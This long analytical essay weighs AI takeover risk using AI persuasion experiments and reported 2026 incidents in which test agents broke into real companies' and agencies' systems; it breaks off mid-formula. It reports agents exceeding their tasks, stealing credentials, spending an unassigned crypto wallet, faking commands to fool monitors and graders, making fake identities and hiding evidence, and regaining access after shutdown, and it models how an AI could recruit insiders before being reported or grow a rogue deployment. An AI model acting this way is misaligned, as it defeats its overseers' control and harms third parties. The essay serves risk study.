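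Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people. The difficulty of turning intelligence into power gives much less protection against this. A rogue AI would have to obtain money, followers, legal authority and weapons, but a president who wanted to stay in office illegally would already have most of these. Lee's suspicious officials might even be working for the president. Sceptical arguments about rogue AI therefore do little to weaken Forethought's warning about coups, unless they are also reasons to think that armed forces and governments will be slow to automate.

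## How well AI persuades in experiments and in the world

The conquerors Ord describes raised armies by persuading people, and the AIs Karnofsky imagines find human helpers before they have any weapons. Sceptics doubt that enough people would cooperate. Experiments can help answer that question, unlike most of this dispute, and researchers have now tested AI persuasion on many thousands of people. AI does extremely well in these tests, but so far it has had little visible effect on politics.

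### AI against champion debaters

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test of AI persuasion so far. Most of the team work at Oxford or at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. AI systems and human persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, publishing their plans before collecting the data.

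In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them. The conversation typically lasted about 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, which were instructed to focus on information.

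The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. In between were the top 87 of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, earned more for each conversation if they did well against the AI, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

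The results below are in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved people by 13 or 14 points, depending on the experiment. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments matched the AI's average, and the best moved people by an estimated 9.9 points.

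Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but they were only about one point more persuasive, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

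Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed had a much larger effect, eliminating its lead over the coached debaters. The debaters had originally taken 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI has the advantage because it gets far more information into the same conversation.

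This explanation is convincing, but the researchers changed length and speed together, so they cannot tell which mattered more. Their rules also put people at a disadvantage by barring them from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply. A campaigner who could paste in prepared answers might close part of the gap.

AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes an earlier series of experiments with more than 76,000 participants and 19 models. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Telling a model to emphasise facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade.

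AISI found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the other party had made things up. An AI could therefore invent evidence and lose little persuasiveness.

Most of the effect had worn off by September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, when 2,782 of the participants rated the same proposals again. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI still led the human persuaders by 1.5 points.

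### Donations, petitions and votes

Anyone trying to gain power needs people to act, and changing their opinions may not be enough. In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on what they gave.

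In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for Forethought, Linch (2026) thinks this comparison overstates the result, because people may treat fractions of a pound very differently from a real donation. The objection is reasonable, since the canvassers' usual job is to find people willing to give much more, and the experiment didn't test that.

Signing a petition is a somewhat more serious act, since it means giving a campaign your name and email address. In another AISI project, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to sign. They used 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants talked to an AI for about seven minutes. The researchers counted them as signing only if they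 went to a separate website, entered their details and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

AI increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause, whereas it changed opinions mostly among people who did not yet agree. The approaches that changed opinions most were no better than others at producing signatures. Supplying information about the issue was one of the best ways to change minds, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the AI combine all the others.

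AI beat the debaters because it could fit many claims into a conversation, but this ability may not explain its power to get people to act. An AI that wanted power would have few sympathisers to mobilise for its own cause, but it could work through causes people already supported.

Voters are harder to move on candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), David Rand and his colleagues had AI systems argue for leading candidates during national election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. Scientific American reports that more than 2,000 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump before and after a conversation, and moved a couple of points towards the AI's candidate. Rand called this "not a huge effect", though Simon (2026) says in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that it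 was larger than the effect of traditional video adverts. Most Americans had known about Trump for years and had probably thought much less about the policy proposals in a typical persuasion experiment, so AI may be less persuasive when people already hold firm views. Differences in the models and methods used could also explain the smaller effect.

### Little sign of it in politics

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for evidence after the American midterm elections of November 2026 that anyone was winning by using AI to persuade, and found almost none. Such evidence would be expected if any campaign or intelligence agency can now use an AI that persuades better than a champion debater. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of this spending, but they lost badly and did about four points worse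 in key races than the polls had predicted. Effective last-minute persuasion should have made them do better than the polls predicted.

A few campaigns tried chatbots that discussed politics with voters by text message. One reported that 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more. Foreign propagandists have not done well either. OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used ChatGPT covered five of them, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Many operations used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

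The chatbot figures are more informative than the rest of this evidence, because they concern the same kind of conversation as the experiments. They show that the approach failed because hardly anyone answered. AI-made adverts are weaker evidence, since the best results in experiments came from conversations. Simon notes that in AISI's earlier study, conversations were 41 to 52 percent more effective than single messages. Polls miss for many reasons, so a four-point error in one direction cannot rule out a half-point AI effect in the other. Investigators may also be less likely to find the operations that work.

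Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, concludes that persuading people is the "easy" part and getting their attention is the hard part. Linch trusts the general impression of AI's effects in the world more than the experiments, and guesses that, across all kinds of persuasion, AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional. Linch (2026) points out in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI at about the normal rate for office work, whereas software engineers adopted it very quickly. The slower adoption is good evidence about ordinary selling, since employers would notice if chatbots brought in more money than their sales staff.

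An experiment on Reddit challenges the sceptics' view. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran accounts with GPT-4o on a forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change their minds. Linch reports that these accounts did better than about 98 percent of real users. The accounts also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Linch considers the experiment unethical but thinks the lying made it more realistic, because an AI trying to take power would lie too. However, the forum's members had come to hear the other side, so the experiment avoided the main obstacle that campaigns face.

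### How a large effect becomes a tiny one

A short calculation shows how the experiments and the elections can both be right. Let r be the share of targeted people who reply, s the share of those who stay for a proper conversation, and e the average effect on the people who stay. If nobody else is affected, the average effect on everyone targeted is

A = r × s × e

The campaign's figures give r = 0.017, and 0.15 is the middle of its range for s. Suppose the chatbot has the full effect that AI had immediately after the conversations in the experiments, so that e is 12.9 points. Then

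A = 0.017 × 0.15 × 12.9 ≈ 0.033

Out of 100,000 voters, 1,700 reply and 255 stay for the full conversation, which moves the average opinion of all 100,000 by about 0.03 points on a 100-point scale. If the conversations take place months before the election and only 1.9 points of the effect on those who stay remain, the average shift falls to about 0.005 points. Even if every reply led to a full conversation, the immediate average shift would be only about 0.22 points.

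A small average effect can still decide a very close election. If the chatbot persuaded one in ten of the people who stay to switch sides, about 26 voters in every 100,000 would switch. Among the nearly 6 million people who voted in Florida in 2000, that would have been about 1,500 voters. George W. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. But nobody could rely on the race being that close, and the other party could use chatbots too.

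It is hard to buy people's attention for AI persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, estimates that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But traditional methods are much easier to use on a large scale. Chen and colleagues expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice on how to vote has already given it their attention, so the company that runs it does not need to find a way to reach them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could flow to such companies, which decide what positions their models argue for.

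Trust is harder to put into the formula. Tadepalli argues that people in experiments trust the AI as a source by default, while a message from an unknown account makes them suspicious. But knowing that they are dealing with a machine does not necessarily make people harder to persuade. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but an AI wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They tended to see an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

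Tomaino's result is a reason to doubt that labels on AI messages would protect anyone, though people may well argue harder about abortion than about when to go jogging. Hearing opposing arguments probably helps more. Voters in a campaign hear from both parties, whereas participants in these experiments heard only one persuader.

### Influence over a few key people

A misaligned AI inside a company might need to win over only the few employees who decide what it can access, check its work or approve its release, rather than the public. Low reply rates would offer no protection, because these employees talk to AI systems all day as part of their jobs. In the formula, r and s would both be close to 1.

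Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that AI could sway the people who audit it, but their participants were members of the public with little at stake. AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). But auditors have tools, colleagues and a professional reason to check an AI's claims, and none of these experiments shows how much difference that makes.

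Eastern Eye reports that in an AISI test, Anthropic's Mythos model created fake identities to persuade people to approve its actions, although nobody had specifically told it to. It then tried to hide the evidence, and the researchers stopped the test after about an hour. This is evidence that a model may try to manipulate people, but much weaker evidence of how well it would do so.

An AI that tries to recruit insiders also faces a risk that a political campaign does not. A voter who ignores a chatbot costs the campaign almost nothing, but an employee who reports one could end the whole attempt. Suppose an AI approaches employees one at a time with a request they ought to refuse. Each has a chance p of agreeing and a chance q of reporting it, and otherwise does nothing. If there are plenty of people to approach, the chance that somebody agrees before anybody reports it is

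p / (p + q)

Suppose an AI approaches employees one at a time until one agrees to its request or reports it. If each employee has a 5 percent chance of agreeing and a 20 percent chance of reporting it, the AI has a 20 percent chance of winning agreement before it is reported. If the AI were skilful enough to raise the first figure to 10 percent and lower the second to 10 percent, its chance would be 50 percent. Avoiding alarm matters as much as winning agreement, so a company can protect itself by making it easy and safe for staff to report odd requests.

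In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that is in their interest and also helps the persuader. Binder worries about this kind of persuasion, which needs no trickery, because people rarely report an offer that is good for them. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson's time as Democratic leader in the US Senate, a post with almost no formal authority. Johnson learned which senators wanted campaign money, which wanted a particular committee seat and which only needed to be seen voting a certain way, and then arranged trades among them. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they needed his favours.

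An AI could keep track of far more people and find far more deals than a person could. Everyone who accepted a deal might be better off, yet wish the AI had not become so powerful. Anyone who refused would lose the whole benefit and do almost nothing to stop others from accepting. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Rules against manipulation would not prevent what Binder describes. Competition between AIs might prevent it by giving people better offers elsewhere, though Binder suspects small advantages could compound until one AI was far ahead.

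An AI could also gain influence by giving good advice. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, argues that it will usually be in people's interest to trust what the AI tells them, which makes a salesman the wrong comparison. They may not notice the occasional piece of advice that serves the AI instead, and a manager who checked everything would fall behind one who didn't. Leaders have always had advisers with their own aims, and they often handle this by consulting several who disagree. That could work with AI too, as long as the leader understands the subject well enough to judge between the advisers and they are not secretly on the same side.

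### Long relationships

The human persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the people they talked to, and most people are probably influenced far more by friends and partners. An older forum post, *Risks from AI persuasion*, argues that short conversations with strangers seldom change what people do in important ways, and that the main limit on persuasion is the personal time it takes. AI could remove that limit without being unusually persuasive, by spending hundreds of hours with each person. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, likewise expect increasingly humanlike systems to gain persuasive power by forming ongoing relationships with users.

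There is much less evidence about persuasion over repeated conversations than in single ones. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would renew the persuasive effect as it fades or add to it. They also note that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people whom the listener already knows and trusts. That would protect someone with close friends more than someone whose main confidant is a chatbot. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk by Gausen on AISI research with nearly 100,000 participants, reports that emotional conversations with AI brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. This casts doubt on the value of such relationships to users, but a relationship can strongly influence people without benefiting them.

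A takeover that began inside an AI company would first need influence over a few key people, and long working relationships with them could help. Mass persuasion would matter more later, if the AI still needed soldiers to fight for it or engineers to keep the electricity on. Even then, it might not need to win them over if they kept going to work while they waited for someone else to act. A politician who wanted to win power through an election would need mass persuasion from the start. The lack of AI persuasion in the midterms is therefore reassuring about elections, but it gives little evidence about whether AI could influence the people who supervise it.

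### Superhuman persuasion and the earliest routes to takeover

Linch argues that persuasion is among the most important AI abilities to worry about, and that people who work on AI safety tend to treat it as one of many. Linch uses the word broadly to include lying, flattery, selective use of true facts, mass propaganda and changing what people expect others to do, for example by convincing each general that all the other generals support a coup. It does not include simply pointing a gun at people or offering them money.

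*Superhuman persuasion* here means being meaningfully better than the best people in several important respects. Linch's examples are an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics, Zhou Enlai at diplomacy or Sam Altman at corporate politics. Such an AI would not have to hypnotise anyone or win every argument. The AI that beat the debaters falls well short of this standard, because writing quickly about British policy for 15 minutes is a small part of what a great politician does.

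The case for doing much more to guard against AI persuasion is roughly that AI already persuades within the human range and could soon go well beyond it, and that many of the earliest and most probable routes to takeover depend on superhuman persuasion. These routes could come early because, as Tadepalli describes the worry, an AI could convince people to act for it before it could act in the world by itself. Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Linch adds that persuasion could do great harm without a takeover, for instance by spreading false beliefs just when people have to make important decisions about AI.

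One objection is that people are already very good at persuasion. A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that evolution shaped the human mind for persuasion far more than for mathematics, because persuading others helped our ancestors have children. If so, AI should overtake people in mathematics and programming long before it does in persuasion. The commenter is not fully convinced, since language models already write persuasive legal arguments and forum posts. Evolution also could not have enabled anyone to write 300 words in under a second, and that speed seems to be AI's advantage over the debaters. But evolution presumably did make people wary of strangers who want something from them, and that wariness is much of the reason the campaign chatbots failed.

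It is also unclear how much more persuasive than the best humans an AI could become. Famous politicians usually rose to power once, in one country, under conditions that suited them, so it is hard to separate their talent from their luck. If their success was mostly luck, even a much more talented AI might often fail. But an AI could try in many places at once and would need to be lucky in only one, unless its failures elsewhere exposed it.

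Most of the essay predates new evidence in November 2026 about how much AI is speeding up AI research, and Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before that research is fully automated. If full automation comes first, a misaligned AI might not need exceptional charm to gain control of an AI company, because there would be fewer researchers left to win over and they would depend on the AI itself to tell them what it was doing.

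## Whether AI can gain money, computers and access on its own

An AI that failed to win people over might still be able to take what it needed. In Ord's scenario, an AI's route to power starts with stolen computers and money, and the AIs Karnofsky imagines need somewhere safe to run. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several companies and a government agency while working on tests and research tasks, which gives some evidence of how much an AI can acquire on its own.

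### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the test on computers it had tried to isolate from the internet, and it turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's later technical report, an experimental model that it never intended to release did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

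Agents got around the isolation and reached the internet on 8 July. Some of them inferred that Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data, might hold material relevant to their tasks. They used login details that people had left exposed online, and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to run code on 41 of its servers between 11 and 13 July. They also downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

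According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. When Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. An alarm about other activity inside OpenAI's systems went off on 19 July, and investigators linked the agents to the break-in on 20 July, 12 days after they had reached the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had already flagged suspicious activity in the same series of tests, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop.

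The agents took passwords and a limited amount of internal data from Hugging Face. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers but had to rebuild a compromised group of computers. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that one agent decided against deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", but kept using its stolen access.

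### Other break-ins

The first row below is based on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The others are based on Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and its later, longer assessment. In each Claude case, the task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information.

| Model | What it reached | When its developer found out | Known harm |
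|---|---|---|---|
| Internal OpenAI model, asked to research medical spending | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | By 12 August, within eight weeks | It read non-public files, but OpenAI found no sign that it saw patient records |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional one | July | It copied user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 computers that installed its malicious software, and a security company's database | July | It stole the security company's login details |
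| Internal Claude research model | One company's online application | July | It broke in, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems belonging to third parties | August, about seven months later | Anthropic's preliminary view is that this was no worse than the other cases |

The Australian government found out even later than OpenAI. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, and OpenAI emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, almost 12 weeks later. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff noticed it the next day. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the company's response.

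Anthropic's models were told they had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test and left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic found the first three cases only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to check its records, and the earliest dated from April. The two victims it could reach had noticed nothing. A later search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious as these four. Google and Meta have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

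### Whether the agents wanted power

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic found an agent collecting resources for its own purposes. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in a by-product of its models' attempts to solve the test, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. When Scientific American asked Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, in effect whether the agents had run amok, he said no.

The incidents fit a modest version of instrumental convergence. The agents acquired passwords and administrator rights because these were useful for passing a test. But passing a test is a narrow goal, or in Bales's terms not broadly scoped, and an agent that has passed has no further use for other people's servers.

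Many of the agents recognised they were going beyond their assignment, which is more worrying. Axios quotes one that noted this and then carried on because the task seemed impossible and its "peers" were doing the same. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a close parallel to Thorstad's example of the bank he would not rob. During a test in June, an OpenAI model found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and used it to make a payment. It had considered whether this was ethical and reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

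Anthropic placed more blame on its models as it learned more about the incidents. In July, it blamed them mainly on the faulty set-up, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers then reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it continued the attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. In a simulated version of the case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

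Training may be partly responsible. Forlini cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks OpenAI's automated graders probably rewarded cheating they did not detect, making the models more likely to cheat again. If so, developers could be teaching agents to treat other people's computers as theirs to use when a task is hard.

One finding fits less well with the idea that the agents were only pursuing their tasks. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI found 27 cases in which an unreleased model, during training, left itself notes to ignore its normal constraints. In one note, the model wrote that it should feel "no obligation to be subservient". The wording resembles the prompts that people write to get chatbots to drop their rules, so the model may have been imitating text it had seen. The notes would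 be much stronger evidence of a lasting aim if the model had also tried to keep itself running or set resources aside.

### How good AI has become at hacking

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, because it considered the model's hacking ability dangerous. Some sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests and had been released without causing a disaster.

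The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a large, real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws. The jump put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend, which would have reached this level in about November 2026. Epoch AI could not tell how much better the model was at finding new flaws. The number of reported flaws rose sharply once Anthropic's partners started using it, but so did spending on the search.

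AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model also did significantly better than its predecessors at simulated multi-step attacks. But Quinn reports that those tests could not establish whether it could attack well-defended systems. The Hugging Face incident is useful here because the target was a working technology company, though the attackers were OpenAI's models and many of them worked together.

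Several of the break-ins took little skill. Anthropic says its models used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents also pulled data from an FBI crime statistics site using access codes that people had left online. The data was already public, and the researchers who found this said almost anyone could have obtained the codes. Claude's internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one. An AI that can search this widely can look for a poorly secured target instead of defeating good security. Ordinary precautions would therefore block much of the access these agents gained.

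### Earning money and hiring people

Stolen access tends to disappear when the owner notices, so an AI that wanted to last would do better with an income. Mythos 5 tried to get money and failed. It needed a phone number to register an email address, and it tried to pay for one by using other people's payment credentials and looking for cryptocurrency. It eventually found a free email service that did not ask for a number. The same model later broke into a security company's database, so at least in this case, breaking in was easier for it than making a small payment.

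AI has also struggled to run lawful businesses. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model found suppliers, set prices and answered customers, but it also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to staff who asked. The shop started with about $1,000 and finished with less than $800. Newer models and better tools largely ended the losses later that year. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* then tried a similar AI-run shop in their newsroom and talked the AI into giving away its stock, which left the shop more than $1,000 in debt.

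In autumn 2025, the company Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency for about two weeks. Two made money and four lost money, including GPT-5, which lost more than 60 percent. The trial was too short to reveal much about skill, and the models in all of these experiments were much weaker than those of late 2026.

Better arithmetic would not have stopped customers from talking the shop out of its stock. A business has to protect its money from people trying to get it, and an AI that had to hide what it was could not easily go to court or complain to its bank. More capable models may be harder to cheat, but also more willing to cheat others. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 fixed prices in a business test, although the model had earlier described price-fixing as unethical.

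Hiring people is easier in principle, since many online workers never meet their employer. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve an anti-bot puzzle by claiming to have poor eyesight. A researcher had to operate the website for it. Current agents can use websites themselves, so the remaining obstacles are mostly payment and identity checks, like the one that stopped Mythos 5 from getting its phone number.

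### An early stage of something larger

Cotra helped investigate the Hugging Face incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. The agents had already worked out how to get the answers to their test, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how to fool the automated system that scored them. Cotra had assumed instead that a few agents had escaped separately to look for the answers. Some agents agreed to risk failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something. In about 7 percent of the records she and her colleagues examined, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another.

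Cotra thinks this was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full takeover through the AI company itself. In late August, she expected that within six months leading agents would be able to set up a *rogue deployment*, meaning AI that keeps running inside a company without its knowledge. In the company takeover she imagines, this would be the rogue group's first step, and the deployment could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. She did not predict a takeover within six months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom The Peak quotes, went further and wrote that the public evidence is consistent with such deployments having existed at some point after 12 July, which is true but means only that nobody has ruled them out.

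"Halfway" is a judgement about how the agents behaved, such as how many cooperated and how much they deceived, not a claim that half the obstacles to a takeover have gone. The cooperation is less surprising than it first appears, because OpenAI had trained its experimental model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Karnofsky's argument depends on AIs coordinating, and these did so without being told to, but they had similar tasks and nothing to compete for. However, they made little effort to hide from people, as Cotra points out, and agents that did would be harder to catch.

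Steckler doubts that such break-ins lead to military takeover. He was once responsible for about $400 million of army equipment, and he says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with complete control of the internet and the power grid. In Cotra's route, the AI wouldn't face this difficulty until later, because it starts with a company's computers and waits for people to give it the rest. Both could be right, since a rogue deployment might survive inside a company for years and influence how the company trained later models without ever commanding soldiers.

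### Keeping what they take

The agents sometimes recovered what they had lost. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that they had taken over an internal software service. It shut the service down and cancelled their passwords. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found a new way to exchange messages. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's agents had also been posting messages on an old German-language wiki since 24 May. When a moderator began deleting their pages, they posted backups, according to SiliconANGLE. The editing stopped on 22 June, the day after visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on the site.

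None of this required much determination. If a company keeps starting agents with the same abilities and the same impossible tasks, some of them will look for the same openings. Their persistence therefore came from OpenAI, which ran the agents on its own computers and in late July shut down the experimental model and others in its family. Anthropic likewise found that Claude had not copied itself elsewhere in any of its first three cases. The malicious software that Mythos 5 published lasted about an hour before the site's automatic security removed it.

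An AI that escaped its developer's computers would have to grow faster than people could remove it. Suppose that each week it earns or steals enough to increase its number of copies by a fraction g, and that defenders then shut down a fraction d of them. The number of copies N changes as follows:

N(next week) = N(this week) × (1 + g) × (1 − d)

If the number of copies grows by 10 percent a week, the population shrinks only if defenders remove more than about 9 percent of it a week. A thousand copies would become about 1,550 after ten weeks if defenders removed 5 percent a week, but only about 280 if they removed 20 percent. Defenders might also suddenly get better at finding copies, since whatever reveals one may reveal the others. The 2026 incidents can't be used to estimate the growth rate, g, because none of the agents earned anything. They do suggest that the removal rate, d, could be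 close to zero at first, because developers took weeks or months to notice break-ins that the agents had hardly tried to hide.

Good evidence that AI can hold resources would be a model that runs on computers outside its developer's control, pays for them itself, and is still running months after people discovered it and began trying to remove it. Survival alone would be weaker evidence, because the Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers a decade later despite a joint effort by companies and governments to remove it. But Conficker could run unnoticed on an ordinary office computer, whereas the most capable AI models need large numbers of specialised chips, and whoever pays for those chips has a good reason to check how they are being used. Researchers could measure how fast agents gain resources and how fast defenders remove them by giving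 agents some money and computers on a closed network and having a security team try to remove them. The trial would have to last for weeks, because an agent that gains access within a day may still be removed by the end of the month.

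## How much AI depends on laboratories, factories and human hands

An AI with stolen computers and money would still depend on people to generate its electricity and make its chips. The need for physical testing could also limit what it invents, because most new technologies have to work in a laboratory before a factory can make them. Much of the disagreement about AI takeover is about how much these constraints would slow an AI that thinks better than any person.

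### Proofs and experiments

By August 2026, AI systems had begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, as Binder notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. AI can advance quickly in mathematics because it needs only computers to produce a proof and check it. A chemist with a million ideas for a better battery, by contrast, would have to build some of the batteries and wait to see how long they lasted.

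AI research falls between the two. Its experiments run on computers, but they use a lot of computing power and can take weeks. The best evidence of how much AI speeds up this research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

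The true figure could be well above or below two. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work. The result still surprised several forecasters. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

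Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. She did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If only the methods improve faster than before, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
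2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the experiments do not increase, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help just to keep up the new pace. She puts the necessary speedup today at very roughly ten.

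Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down.

If Cotra is right, researchers who work ten times as fast have only doubled overall progress, even though their experiments need no test tubes. Her second step is an example of a standard formula in economics:

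R = L^a × E^(1 − a)

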